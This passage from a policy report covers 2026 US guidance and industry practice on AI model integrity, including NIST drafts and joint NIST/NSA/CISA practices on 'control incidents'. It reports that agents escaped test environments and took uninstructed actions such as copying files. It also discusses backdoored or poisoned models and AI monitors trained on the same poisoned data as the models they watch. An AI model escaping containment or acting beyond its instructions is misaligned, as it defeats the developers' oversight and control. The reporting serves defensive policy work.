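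In January, NIST asked industry for advice on securing AI agents and named backdoors and data poisoning among the risks (Collins, 2026, *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*). Its later work dealt more directly with integrity. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes a NIST draft on protecting access, computing and data storage in AI data centres, which was open for comment until 25 September. The draft is voluntary, but the government has made similar NIST documents conditions for its contractors. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving training data and models, and work on logs, provenance and forensic evidence. If NIST carries out those plans, investigators will have some of the records they need.

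On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for companies that train and test AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. The practices followed a summer in which agents from several companies escaped from such environments, and they accordingly concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the agencies count the actions of a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so the main definition excludes them.

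The distinction is logical, because a backdoored model is following an attacker's instructions and the law already has a category for cyberattacks. But it will be hard to apply during an incident, because when an agent starts copying files it shouldn't touch, nobody yet knows whether it went wrong by itself or somebody deliberately trained it to do that.

Several of the practices would help in either case. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask companies to give agents only the access they need, watch for ways of copying model weights, and bring in outside auditors. They also ask companies to preserve the weights and training environment as far as an investigation requires, which is a modest version of the archive Banerjee and Aarne want. Under the practices, senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk before a run starts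 or resumes, which is sensible for accidents but doesn't protect against the leaders themselves.

The White House ordered an AI information-sharing centre in 2025, but in February 2026 a CISA official could not say when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre was then planned for critical infrastructure that uses AI, but Banerjee and Aarne had wanted it to include AI developers too.

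An executive order in June created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which involves AI developers. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the clearinghouse collects software flaws found by AI models, confirms them and helps companies fix them. This could close some of the holes an intruder would use to reach a training system, but a software patch cannot fix a poisoned dataset. The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would deal with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

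The legal protection that Banerjee and Aarne asked for also does not appear close. The Department of Homeland Security revived a council for sharing information about threats to critical infrastructure but dropped its predecessor's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. As of November, CISA, which would belong to the proposed centre, had no visible role in the White House's new AI task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

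There were fewer binding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification as well as theft, but lets them choose the methods. At the federal level, Senators Cantwell and Rounds were still urging the administration in mid-October to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

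### What developers had adopted

Companies have made the most progress on integrity measures that also protect secrecy. The 12 safety policies that METR compared all deal with securing model weights, which also makes a swap attack harder. But a company can promise to control access without promising to verify the running model or keep a record of every dataset. Some developers may do more than they publish, since a company's internal measures are mostly invisible from outside.

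Outside checks have increased in some places. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine one week of the Hugging Face incident, and Johnson reports criticism that developers depend too much on a few small organisations like these instead of established security firms. METR's president told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much material for people to read. The three agencies advise against relying on AI monitors alone. If an attacker has poisoned data that a company uses for all its models, the monitor may have been trained on the same poisoned data as the model it monitors.
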